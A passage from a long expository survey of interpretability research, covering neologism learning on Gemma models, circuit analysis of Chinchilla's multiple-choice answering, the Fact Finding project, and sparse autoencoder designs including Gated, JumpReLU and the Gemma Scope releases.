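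They also argue that words settle at a useful level of detail. "Thing" is too vague to be useful, while a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would never be needed again. They place mechanistic interpretability near the over-detailed end, and tests that look only at a model's outputs near the vague end. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", and someone with a word for a model's idea of a good answer could ask for a good but short one.

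Hewitt and colleagues accept the objection that any concept can be described in ordinary English, if at length, but they think conversation would suffer, as it would if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but a weaker one that they help people understand, since a name lets people refer to a concept without telling them what it is. Hewitt and colleagues agree, and add that the learner must be able to grasp the new concept, which is why Schut and her co-authors taught champions.

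They also reply to researchers who hope to map all of a model's circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations. They argue that such a map would not scale to large models, and that biologists' full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to explain the animal. The comparison is imperfect because a wiring diagram doesn't show activity, whereas researchers can read every activation of a language model as it runs.

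The February paper included three small experiments on Gemma 2B, one of Google's openly released language models. One experiment replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. The unmodified model never met these limits, but many answers did with the new word. Another experiment used a new word to request variety. Without it, Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often when guessing a number from 1 to 9 that 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. With the new word, its guesses spread out and the chance rose sharply.

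Only the third experiment communicated a concept from the model to people. Gemma rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When the new word replaced "good" in requests for an "extremely good" answer, the answers averaged 3.8 on Gemma's own scale. When it replaced "good" in requests for an "extremely not good" answer, they averaged 3.2. Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe with the second wording on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The gap of 0.6 is modest, and because it compares two uses of the new word, it does not show that the word works better than "good".

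### Training a single embedding

The full method followed in October 2025 in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), which used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with about four billion parameters. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The researchers added one token to the vocabulary, for example "~short", and gave it a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. They froze every other parameter, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

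The model learns a new word from examples, without a definition. The researchers took questions from LIMA, a public collection of varied instructions, and added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer." They paired each question with two answers. The chosen answer came from a stronger language model given an English instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." The rejected one was Gemma's default answer. Training gradually adjusts the word's embedding to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

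In symbols, the method minimises the average over all training examples of

*L* = −log σ(β[log *p*(*y*⁺)/*p*(*y*⁻) − log *p*₀(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁻)]) − log σ(β log *p*(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁺))

and it changes nothing except the new embedding. Here *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, *p* is the probability that the model currently gives an answer to the question, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the model comes to prefer the chosen answer more strongly than it did at the start. The second falls as the chosen answer itself becomes more probable.

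Both papers print a plus sign before the *p*₀ ratio, but Hewitt and colleagues describe the preference as relative to its starting value, which requires a minus sign. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) restates the formula with a minus sign. Since *p*₀ stays constant, the sign affects only where the first term levels off.

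The second term matters because the first has a loophole. The log probabilities in the table are invented, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers. The table uses β = 0.2, as in the February experiments.

| Stage | Log probability, chosen | Log probability, rejected | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −40 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Chosen answer gains | −50 | −45 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
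| Both answers lose | −70 | −100 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

In the last row, the model has made both answers less probable and the rejected one much less so, which fully satisfies the first term. Hewitt and colleagues saw this happen in early trials, where the model's text became incoherent. With the second term added, this outcome scores worst of the three. They also tried a plain objective that only raises the probability of the chosen answer. It did slightly better on two of seven concepts and much worse on several others.

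### Seven simple concepts

For each of the seven concepts, the researchers trained a word on 700 questions with three sampled answers each, which makes 2,100 training instances, and tested it on 100 other LIMA questions. Four concepts could be scored by counting words or sentences. For the other three, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro rated the answers from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of a gap that the word closes:

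gap closed = (score with the word − Gemma's usual score) / (training data's score − Gemma's usual score)

For short answers, that comes to (54.0 − 787.1) / (90.1 − 787.1), or 105%. The last two columns of the table come from a later test, in which descriptions of the word replaced it.

| Concept | Measure | Gemma alone | Training data | With new word | Gap closed, new word | Gap closed, long description | Gap closed, best synonym |
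|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | % of words | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | rating | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | rating | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
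| Wrong answers | rating | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap, with poor results only for long text. This average counts overshooting the target as extra success, although a 54-word answer is no better than a 90-word one when the examples had 90 words. Capping every score at 100% lowers the average only to 90%. A more serious weakness is that word counts don't measure whether a 54-word response still answers the question.

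The next experiment tested this on five concepts drawn at random from AxBench, a benchmark for methods that steer language models. The concepts included references to islands and to salaries and payments. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Answers written with the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91. Answers that Gemma wrote with the concept spelled out in English scored between 1.72 and 1.92, and answers without the concept scored 0.4 or less. The new word and the English description scored about the same on four of the five concepts. On payments, the new word scored 1.54 and the description 1.72, mainly because the answers written with the new word followed the instruction less well.

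These results show that an embedding can learn a concept from examples. They barely test the February paper's argument, because English already had a phrase for each of the 12 concepts, and the researchers used those phrases to produce the training data.

The researchers also tried putting ten examples of a concept into the prompt without any training. On five of the simple concepts, this closed 46% of the gap for Gemma, compared with about 100% for trained words. For the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash, the examples alone closed 96%. The advantage of a trained word may therefore shrink as models improve. The neologism experiments used only small Gemma models.

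The phrasing of the request also matters. Words trained only on "Give me a ~concept answer" closed about 101% of the gap when tested with that phrase, but an average of 75% across a set of phrasings that included new ones. Training on 16 phrasings, six of them negative, raised that average to 96%. This result is some of the better evidence that the trained tokens can act like words, because it shows that they can work in a range of sentences rather than only one.

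### Three words at once

Hewitt and colleagues then trained three words together, for answers that are short, answers that contain more numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The last concept, "likely," is the only one in the October study with no ready English instruction. An answer counts as "likely" if its average log probability per byte exceeds the reference answer's by at least 0.03. The researchers used training answers that met two or three of the criteria to train combined requests, such as "Give me a numerical, likely answer."

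A prompt with five examples, used for comparison, did better than the trained words on "short" alone (92% of answers against 74%). The two methods were nearly level on "numerical" and on the pairs that included "short". The trained words did better on "likely" alone (67% against 28%), on "likely" combined with "numerical", and on all three together (a harmonic mean of 0.48 against 0.39). The harmonic mean combines the success rates of the separate concepts, so it is not the share of answers that met every request.

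The new word for "likely" seems to add something beyond brevity, though brevity accounts for most of its success. When asked only for a short answer, the model gave answers that also counted as likely 72% of the time, more often than when asked for a likely one. Hewitt and colleagues deny that the model simply shortens its answers, and point out that only 4% of its answers were short when they asked for numbers and likelihood together. Only 24% of the answers to that combined request were likely, compared with 10% when they asked for numbers alone, which produced about as few short answers. Some of that increase may also come from dropping numbers, since the share of numerical answers fell from 97% to 77%.

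### Asking the model what the word means

The part of the work closest to Kim's original aim began by accident. The researchers had trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The list began with a false claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the second synonym was "lack". In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a Columbia University blog post about both papers, Hewitt recalls that the team took this for a failure, then tried asking for "a lack answer".

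Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, meaning one that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on the model.

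They turned the accident into a two-part procedure. In self-verbalisation, the model describes its new word in ordinary language. In plug-in evaluation, the researchers replace the word in the prompt with that description and measure whether the model behaves the same way. The second step is necessary because a language model will confidently define anything, as the Greek etymology shows.

Single synonyms did poorly. The first word on each list closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best word for each concept closed 39%. Gemma's most apt list was for long text, but two of its words, "extensive" and "lengthy", closed 11% and 13%.

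Many of the odd synonyms may come from the word used to initialize each embedding rather than from a private machine vocabulary. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms for the trained word. The embedding for short text started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". Training the same concept from several starting words would show how much of a synonym list comes from training.

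This doubt applies less to "lack" than to most examples, but "lack" is still a weaker case than the story suggests. It closed about 65% of the gap in length to single-sentence answers, while the synonym "statement" closed 86%. The request's wording alone cannot explain the effect, since "a record answer" left Gemma's length unchanged. Still, a person who heard "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing. The transfer to Gemini is also less surprising than it would be between unrelated models, because Google built Gemma on Gemini research.

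To get longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma 12 questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and supplied the opening words of each reply. For comparison, they asked almost the same questions without the new word. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed both sets of replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, or 78% with scores capped at 100%.

That figure overstates how well the model can describe itself. Every question also asked for an answer of the new kind, so the replies showed the behaviour as well as describing it, and Gemini could have written a good instruction from those examples alone. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the "like" word, whose transcripts are full of "like", though that instruction closed only 32% of the gap. The flattery transcripts show the behaviour just as clearly, since nearly all of them flatter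 the reader.

A high score in plug-in evaluation also does not guarantee a correct description, because the evaluation only checks that the description has an effect on the model. For wrong answers, the training data came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, but the instruction distilled from Gemma's replies asks for a random word or a random string of characters. That instruction scored 9.3 for wrongness against 7.6 for the training data, or 127% under the formula, even though answering "banana" to every question is different from making a factual error.

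Hewitt writes in the blog post that nobody has worked out when models can describe what they have learned, and he wonders whether they do so less well when a concept is less tied to particular words.

Neither paper tests whether people understand the model better. The grandmasters in the chess project had to solve new puzzles, but in these papers counts and other language models did all the scoring. People could also already name the seven concepts that had descriptions, and the test of "likely" measured only control. A study closer to the chess project would give people the description of an unfamiliar concept and ask them to predict the model's next answers, with a control group who had seen only examples.

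### Follow-ups in 2026

Hewitt and colleagues presented the October paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It is the only paper on new words among his 2026 publications. Hewitt is now an assistant professor at Columbia University, and his page there still lists him as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. He also highlights an article titled *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The chess work relies on that hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions.

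Park and colleagues, three Columbia students, compared the method with two alternatives on Mistral 7B, an open model from a French company. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. For short answers, the trained word and a plain English instruction each closed 95% of the gap. For the children's answers, the instruction did better, closing 86% against the word's 69%. Both the words and the instructions beat LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small set of parameters, but the fine-tuned model often repeated itself endlessly, and Park and colleagues warn that a better training set-up might change the result. When they used the two separately trained words in one request, the children's word closed only 23% of its gap.

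That last result matters for the February argument because a vocabulary can grow only if words learned at different times work together. Hewitt and colleagues had trained their three words jointly. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) reported that new tokens for skills, such as operations on strings of digits, could combine without joint training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports much less success with separately learned blocks of 20 embeddings. Each block worked alone, but two in one prompt gave the right result at most 7.6% of the time on average. Applying them in two successive calls to the model worked at least 88% of the time. A repeat of the *Skill Neologisms* set-up reached 12.5% to 13.6% in one order and 44.0% to 89.8% in the other.

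The blocks combined with operations that the model had learned in its original training, and with the particular new blocks they were trained alongside. But on one model, replacing one of those new blocks with another that performed the same operation cut the median accuracy from 98.0% to 12.7%. This evidence is indirect, because skills on digits differ greatly from styles of answer, but it suggests that a trained embedding can work well on its own and still lack the property that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim most wanted from words.

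One variant, *Concept Tokens* (2026), trains the new word's token on texts about the concept, such as the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower with the name replaced by the token throughout. Another, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), links harmful behaviour to a new word during fine-tuning and then deletes the word so that users of the released model cannot type it.

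## Circuits and sparse autoencoders in the mechanistic team

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that a complete map of circuits would not scale to large models. In 2023, the mechanistic team had begun testing how far circuit analysis could go. Most known circuits had come from small models, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

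### How Chinchilla picks a letter

The task came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options labelled A to D. The model has to recognise the right option and then output its letter. A 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, but reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. It was the only one of three sizes to beat chance on an artificial test that required matching a given word to its letter but no other knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues studied this matching step and left how the model knows the answer for later work.

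Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a vector called a query at the receiving position, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. It then copies the values from the positions whose keys match the query. An MLP works on one position at a time, using thousands of units called neurons. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model's last step turns that total into a score for each possible next token.

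Because the scores come from a sum, the researchers could calculate each component's direct contribution. They subtracted its average contribution to all four letters from its contribution to the right one, so a component that raises every letter equally has a net effect of zero. If a head adds 2 to the score for A and nothing to the others, its average contribution is 0.5 and its net effect on A is 1.5. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

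A direct contribution may not matter if a later layer cancels it, so the team also used activation patching. Suppose the answer to one question is B and the answer to another is D. The researchers run the model on the first question, but replace one component's output with the output it produced on the second. If the model's answer moves towards D, that component carries information about which letter is right. When they patched all 45 components together, the model's answer moved to the other question's letter with most of its usual accuracy.

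Patching one component at a time gave messier results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. Later layers may weaken scores that are too strong. They may also compensate for changes to an earlier component, in which case the measurement partly reflects the intervention.

The most important heads, which the team named correct letter heads, copy the letter of the right option to the end of the prompt, which raises that letter's score. The labels alone don't identify the right option, because Chinchilla processes text from left to right and has not yet reached the text of option B when it processes the label "B". Other heads, named content gatherers, copy information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. The most prominent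 content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, affects the answer almost entirely through this indirect route, and the team noticed it because of its large total effect in the patching experiment.

This outline does not explain what the queries and keys represent. Lieberum and colleagues found that, after subtracting the averages, they could compress the queries and keys of each correct letter head to three numbers each without hurting its performance. Plotted in three dimensions, the keys for the four letters formed a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right letter. They guessed that the three numbers encode something like "the Nth item in a list", and changed the prompts to test this.

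| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three numbers recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads therefore use some information that applies to other labels and some that is specific to A, B, C and D. The team wrote a short program that describes what a correct letter head does, but warned that its variable names are accurate only to a first approximation. The program could not predict what the head would do with labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

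The methods scaled to a large model, Chinchilla, at least for the last steps of one task on six topics that the model handles well. But the explanation was reliable only on the kind of prompt the team had derived it from. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who most need predictions about inputs that nobody has tried.

### Looking for facts in the neurons

The Chinchilla study did not explain how the model knows which option is right. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) examined a simpler case of factual knowledge. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They wanted to explain, neuron by neuron, how the model gets from the name to the sport.

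They chose facts because they expected the model to store them in compressed form. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes superposition as a hypothesised cause. Under this hypothesis, a layer with *n* activations represents many more than *n* concepts, each as its own direction. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so concepts interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable because only a few concepts are present in any one input. Facts seem well suited to this kind of storage because there are always more to learn and the model rarely needs to recall two athletes' sports at the same word.

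In the first stage, the team found that it could remove most of the model without much effect on the task. It kept two attention layers, which bring the first name to the position of the surname, and five MLP layers, which turn the two names into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, the MLP layers recalled the sport correctly 86% of the time.

The team could not explain what happened inside those five layers. Its main hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each full name into an almost unique code, and the later ones look up the sport for that code. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the early layers, but its accuracy rose steadily through them. A weaker version of the hypothesis may still be true, but the researchers found it very hard to prove or refute, and they stopped after six to seven months of full-time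 work.

The team concluded that the failure was not very surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone guess that George Brett plays baseball, so a network can only memorise the pairs. A network that solves a problem by a general rule must compute intermediate results that researchers can look for, but a lookup table has none. The team acknowledged a gap in the evidence, since 1,500 facts are too few to determine what five layers of about 10,000 neurons each do.

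The failure changed what the team tried to explain. Nanda and his colleagues advised others to treat the early layers as a black box that supplies facts, and to study how the model represents those facts and later uses them. They recommended probes and sparse autoencoders for this work. Anthropic's interpretability team and others had just used sparse autoencoders to find many interpretable directions in small models. Nanda's team had not yet used autoencoders, and guessed that they would not have solved the original problem, because they break activations into parts without showing how the weights compute those parts.

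Autoencoders nevertheless offered a possible solution to a problem in circuit analysis. A circuit diagram is useful only if its parts mean something, and single neurons often seemed not to. If an autoencoder could recover the separate directions, researchers could draw circuits between those instead. Four months after the posts, both of the team's main goals concerned autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

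A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a vector of activations *x* into a much longer vector *f*, with one entry for each unit, or latent, and the decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *x*:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *e*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *d*

*E* and *D* are matrices, *e* and *d* are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is a direction of length 1, and the matching entry of *f* is the amount of that direction that the encoder finds in *x*. Training adjusts all four to make the following sum as small as possible over billions of activation vectors:

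|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, rises with the total activation of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the trade-off between low error and few active latents. The columns of *D* must keep length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making *f* any sparser, by shrinking the entries of *f* and lengthening the columns to match.

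Suppose a layer has two activations and its autoencoder has two latents. The direction for "French" is (1, 0) and the direction for "cooking" is (0.6, 0.8). A real autoencoder has far more latents than the layer has activations, so its directions have to overlap, as these two do. The encoder uses the same two directions, with no constants.

A French sentence unrelated to food has activations (5, 0). Its French latent is 5, but its cooking latent is 0.6 × 5 = 3 when it should be 0. The decoder then produces 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.8, 2.4), so the squared reconstruction error is 1.8² + 2.4² = 9. An English recipe with activations (3, 4) has the reverse problem. Its cooking latent is 5, but its French latent is 3 when it should be 0.

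The penalty discourages the false activation, but it also lowers the true one. Suppose λ is 2 and only the French latent is active. At its correct value of 5, the error is 0 and the penalty is 10. At 4, the error is 1 and the penalty is 8, for a total of 9, so training pushes the activation below its correct value. In general, the total is lowest when a single latent is λ/2 below its true value, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a latent that should be 1 but comes out as ½ when λ is 1.

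The team had other evidence that the encoder was a weak point. In an experiment described in its April 2024 progress update, the team discarded a trained encoder, kept the decoder's directions, and calculated the best latents for each input separately. Autoencoders trained with many active latents had better directions than those trained with few, even when both were tested with few active latents.

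### What the Gated and JumpReLU designs repaired

The ReLU encoder uses the same weighted sum to detect whether a concept is present and to estimate how strongly. The Gated design splits these jobs between two paths. The gate outputs 1 or 0 for each latent, and the other path computes the latent's size. The latent's final value is the product of the two outputs, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate.

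In the example, suppose the gate subtracts 3.5 from each weighted sum and opens if the result is positive. For the French sentence, the sums are 5 for French and 3 for cooking, so the gate opens only for French. The other path leaves the sums unchanged, so the products are 5 and 0, both exactly right.

The table compares this with three ReLU encoders on the French sentence and on a second, less strongly French sentence with activations (4, 0). In each pair of latents, French comes before cooking.

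| Encoder | Latents for (5, 0) | Error | Latents for (4, 0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no constant | 5 and 3 | 9 | 4 and 2.4 | 5.76 |
| ReLU, subtracting 3 | 2 and 0 | 9 | 1 and 0 | 9 |
| ReLU, weights × 2.5, subtracting 7.5 | 5 and 0 | 0 | 2.5 and 0 | 2.25 |
| Threshold at 3.5 | 5 and 0 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 |

A ReLU encoder can remove the false cooking signal only by subtracting a fixed amount, which it also subtracts from the true signal. Larger weights can correct for this at one signal strength but not at others. A threshold removes whatever falls below it and leaves the rest unchanged. It would still wrongly remove the French signal from a weakly French sentence at 3. A strongly French sentence at 6 would produce a false cooking signal of 3.6, just above the threshold.

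To keep the design small, the two paths share their weights apart from a scale for each latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that this sharing makes the gate mathematically equivalent to a threshold on a single path. The gate is still hard to train because it jumps from 0 to 1, which gives no indication of which way to adjust it. The team therefore applied the penalty to the weighted sums behind the gate and added a term that makes those sums useful for reconstruction. The added term increases the computation in each training step by half.

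For a fair comparison, the team gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents. In typical settings, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders still needed half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality. In a small double-blind study, expert raters found the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable, and the team could not tell which were easier to interpret.

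Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, made the threshold explicit. Their JumpReLU encoder has a single path and a separate learned threshold θ for each latent. It leaves a weighted sum unchanged if it is above θ and otherwise sets it to zero. The training objective also changes to

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (number of active latents)

The number of active latents is called L0. With λ at 2, the French latent adds a penalty of 2 at any value above its threshold, so the total is 2 at the correct value of 5 and 3 at the shrunken value of 4. Shrinking the latent therefore no longer lowers the total.

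Counting active latents poses the same problem as the gate, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives ordinary training no signal. The team used a straight-through estimator, an approximation that replaces the missing slope during training with a usable one based on activations close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity than the Gated design or TopK, a method from outside the team that keeps only the *K* largest latents.

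### Gemma Scope

Training autoencoders for every layer of a modern model costs too much for most academic groups. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a free set that the team trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The set covers three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. Two sizes of autoencoder at three places in 68 layers make 408, which is most of the main release. The team also released larger autoencoders at selected layers, with up to about a million latents each, and autoencoders for three layers of Gemma 2 27B.

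The release has more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, and more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. Each autoencoder was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and it stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. The team considered full coverage essential for circuit analysis, because researchers cannot skip layers when they follow a computation through a model.

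Lieberum and colleagues reported three main measures, calculated on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens. L0 is the average number of active latents. The fraction of variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations, so it is 0 for a perfect autoencoder and 1 for one that does no better than that guess. Delta loss, which they treated as primary, is the rise in the language model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

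The Gated study had instead used a percentage called "loss recovered". If a model's loss is 2 normally, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero, the loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/10, or 97%. This figure is close to 100% mostly because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much. Delta loss is just the 0.3. Both metrics measure reconstruction, which the team later judged a misleading guide to usefulness.

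Delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for the other two places, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, so a small error there matters more than a larger error in the output of one MLP. The autoencoders did best on a set of mathematical exercises and worst on a multilingual collection, which the team attributes to the mostly English training text. Autoencoders trained on the basic version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the version that Google further trained to follow instructions.

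Human raters found latents from the JumpReLU, TopK and Gated designs about equally interpretable. The team also had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict when the latent would be active, and again found little difference between the designs. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### Gemma Scope 2

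The team released a successor on 19 December 2025, after it had stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), illustrates an intervention on a model that normally answers a question about its preferences by explaining that it is a language model. Activating a set of "pirate" latents makes it reply that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure.

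The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as a response to a surge of work that uses autoencoders to trace multi-step behaviour.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Latents per autoencoder | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
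| Number of autoencoders | More than 400 (2,000 with all sparsity levels) | No total given |
| Number of latents | More than 30 million | No total given |
| Computing power | More than 20% of GPT-3's training | No total given |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of all five models |
| Tools that span several layers | None | Crosscoders for all five models, cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
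| Test of interpretability | Human raters and language-model explanations | Language-model explanations |

Transcoders are the largest addition. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an autoencoder's, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the computation from latent to latent. Suppose a cooking latent in one layer has the value 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), so it adds (3, 4) to the residual stream. If a latent in a later layer reads the stream with weights (1, 0), it receives a direct contribution of 3. These contributions add up if the attention patterns are held fixed. The calculation no longer includes the neurons in between, which the Fact Finding project failed to explain, but the explanation is only as good as the transcoder's approximation of the MLP.

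Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders extend the idea to several layers at once, because a model may build up one concept over many layers, and separate autoencoders would then find several copies of it. On one example prompt, McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders for the 1-billion-parameter model explained the same share of the influence on the output as single-layer ones, with fewer latents.

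The team also added a training penalty on latents that are active too often, which removed every latent that had been active on more than 10% of tokens. It favoured rarer latents partly because they tend to be easier to interpret. To measure interpretability, the team showed a language model passages on which a latent was active and others on which it was not. The model wrote an explanation of the latent, then had to use it to pick out the active passages from a shuffled list. *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's web page about both releases, says a method called Matryoshka training helped the autoencoders find more useful concepts. In this method, the first latents in the list have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and later ones add detail. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether the method fixes the tendency of broad latents to break up into narrow ones.

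They had become less enthusiastic about the field since 2024. They were still interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical uses such as debugging strange behaviour, but were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", the kind of work that had produced the Gated and JumpReLU designs.

### Whether there is one true list of features

In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed "Do SAEs really find the 'true' concepts in a model?" as an open problem. They use "latent" partly to keep this question open, and reserve "feature" for a concept that the model itself represents. One reason for doubt was that autoencoders of different sizes find different latents when trained on the same activations. A broad latent in a small autoencoder may correspond to several narrow latents in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting.

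The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose that recipes in French have activations (8, 4). The decoder in the toy autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with the French and cooking latents both at 5. If the penalty counts active latents and λ is 2, the penalty is 4. A third latent with the direction (0.894, 0.447) could rebuild the same activations by itself at a value of about 8.94, with a penalty of only 2. If recipes in French are common enough, a larger autoencoder does better to use a latent for the combination, even if the model itself represents French and cooking separately.

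In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) tested the idea of a single correct list of features. Such a canonical list would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members could not be broken down further. The researchers tested completeness by stitching, which Nanda, Leask and others had written about in a July 2024 post. They inserted latents from a large autoencoder into a small one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the small autoencoder had missed. Others behaved much like latents the small autoencoder already had, and could only replace them. Larger autoencoders kept supplying new information, so the smaller lists were incomplete.

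To test atomicity, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions. In the toy example, it would decompose (0.894, 0.447) into about 0.56 times the French direction plus 0.56 times the cooking direction. Latents in real autoencoders often decomposed similarly, into combinations of latents like those of a smaller autoencoder.

These results are strong evidence against treating the latents of any one autoencoder as the units the model itself uses. Such units may still exist, because the training objective may be the reason autoencoders fail to find them. A meta-SAE can't settle the question, because its latents also depend on a size and a penalty that the researchers chose, and the model could still use a direction that is the sum of two others. Leask suggests either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing the autoencoder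 size that suits the task. The mechanistic team took the second approach when it compared autoencoders with simple probes at detecting harmful requests.

### Cammarata's essay and Nanda's reply

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the start-up where McGrath is chief scientist, challenged superposition itself, which Leask's results had not done. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can study neurons without first untangling them. Cammarata helped produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 work on circuits in image models that introduced superposition.

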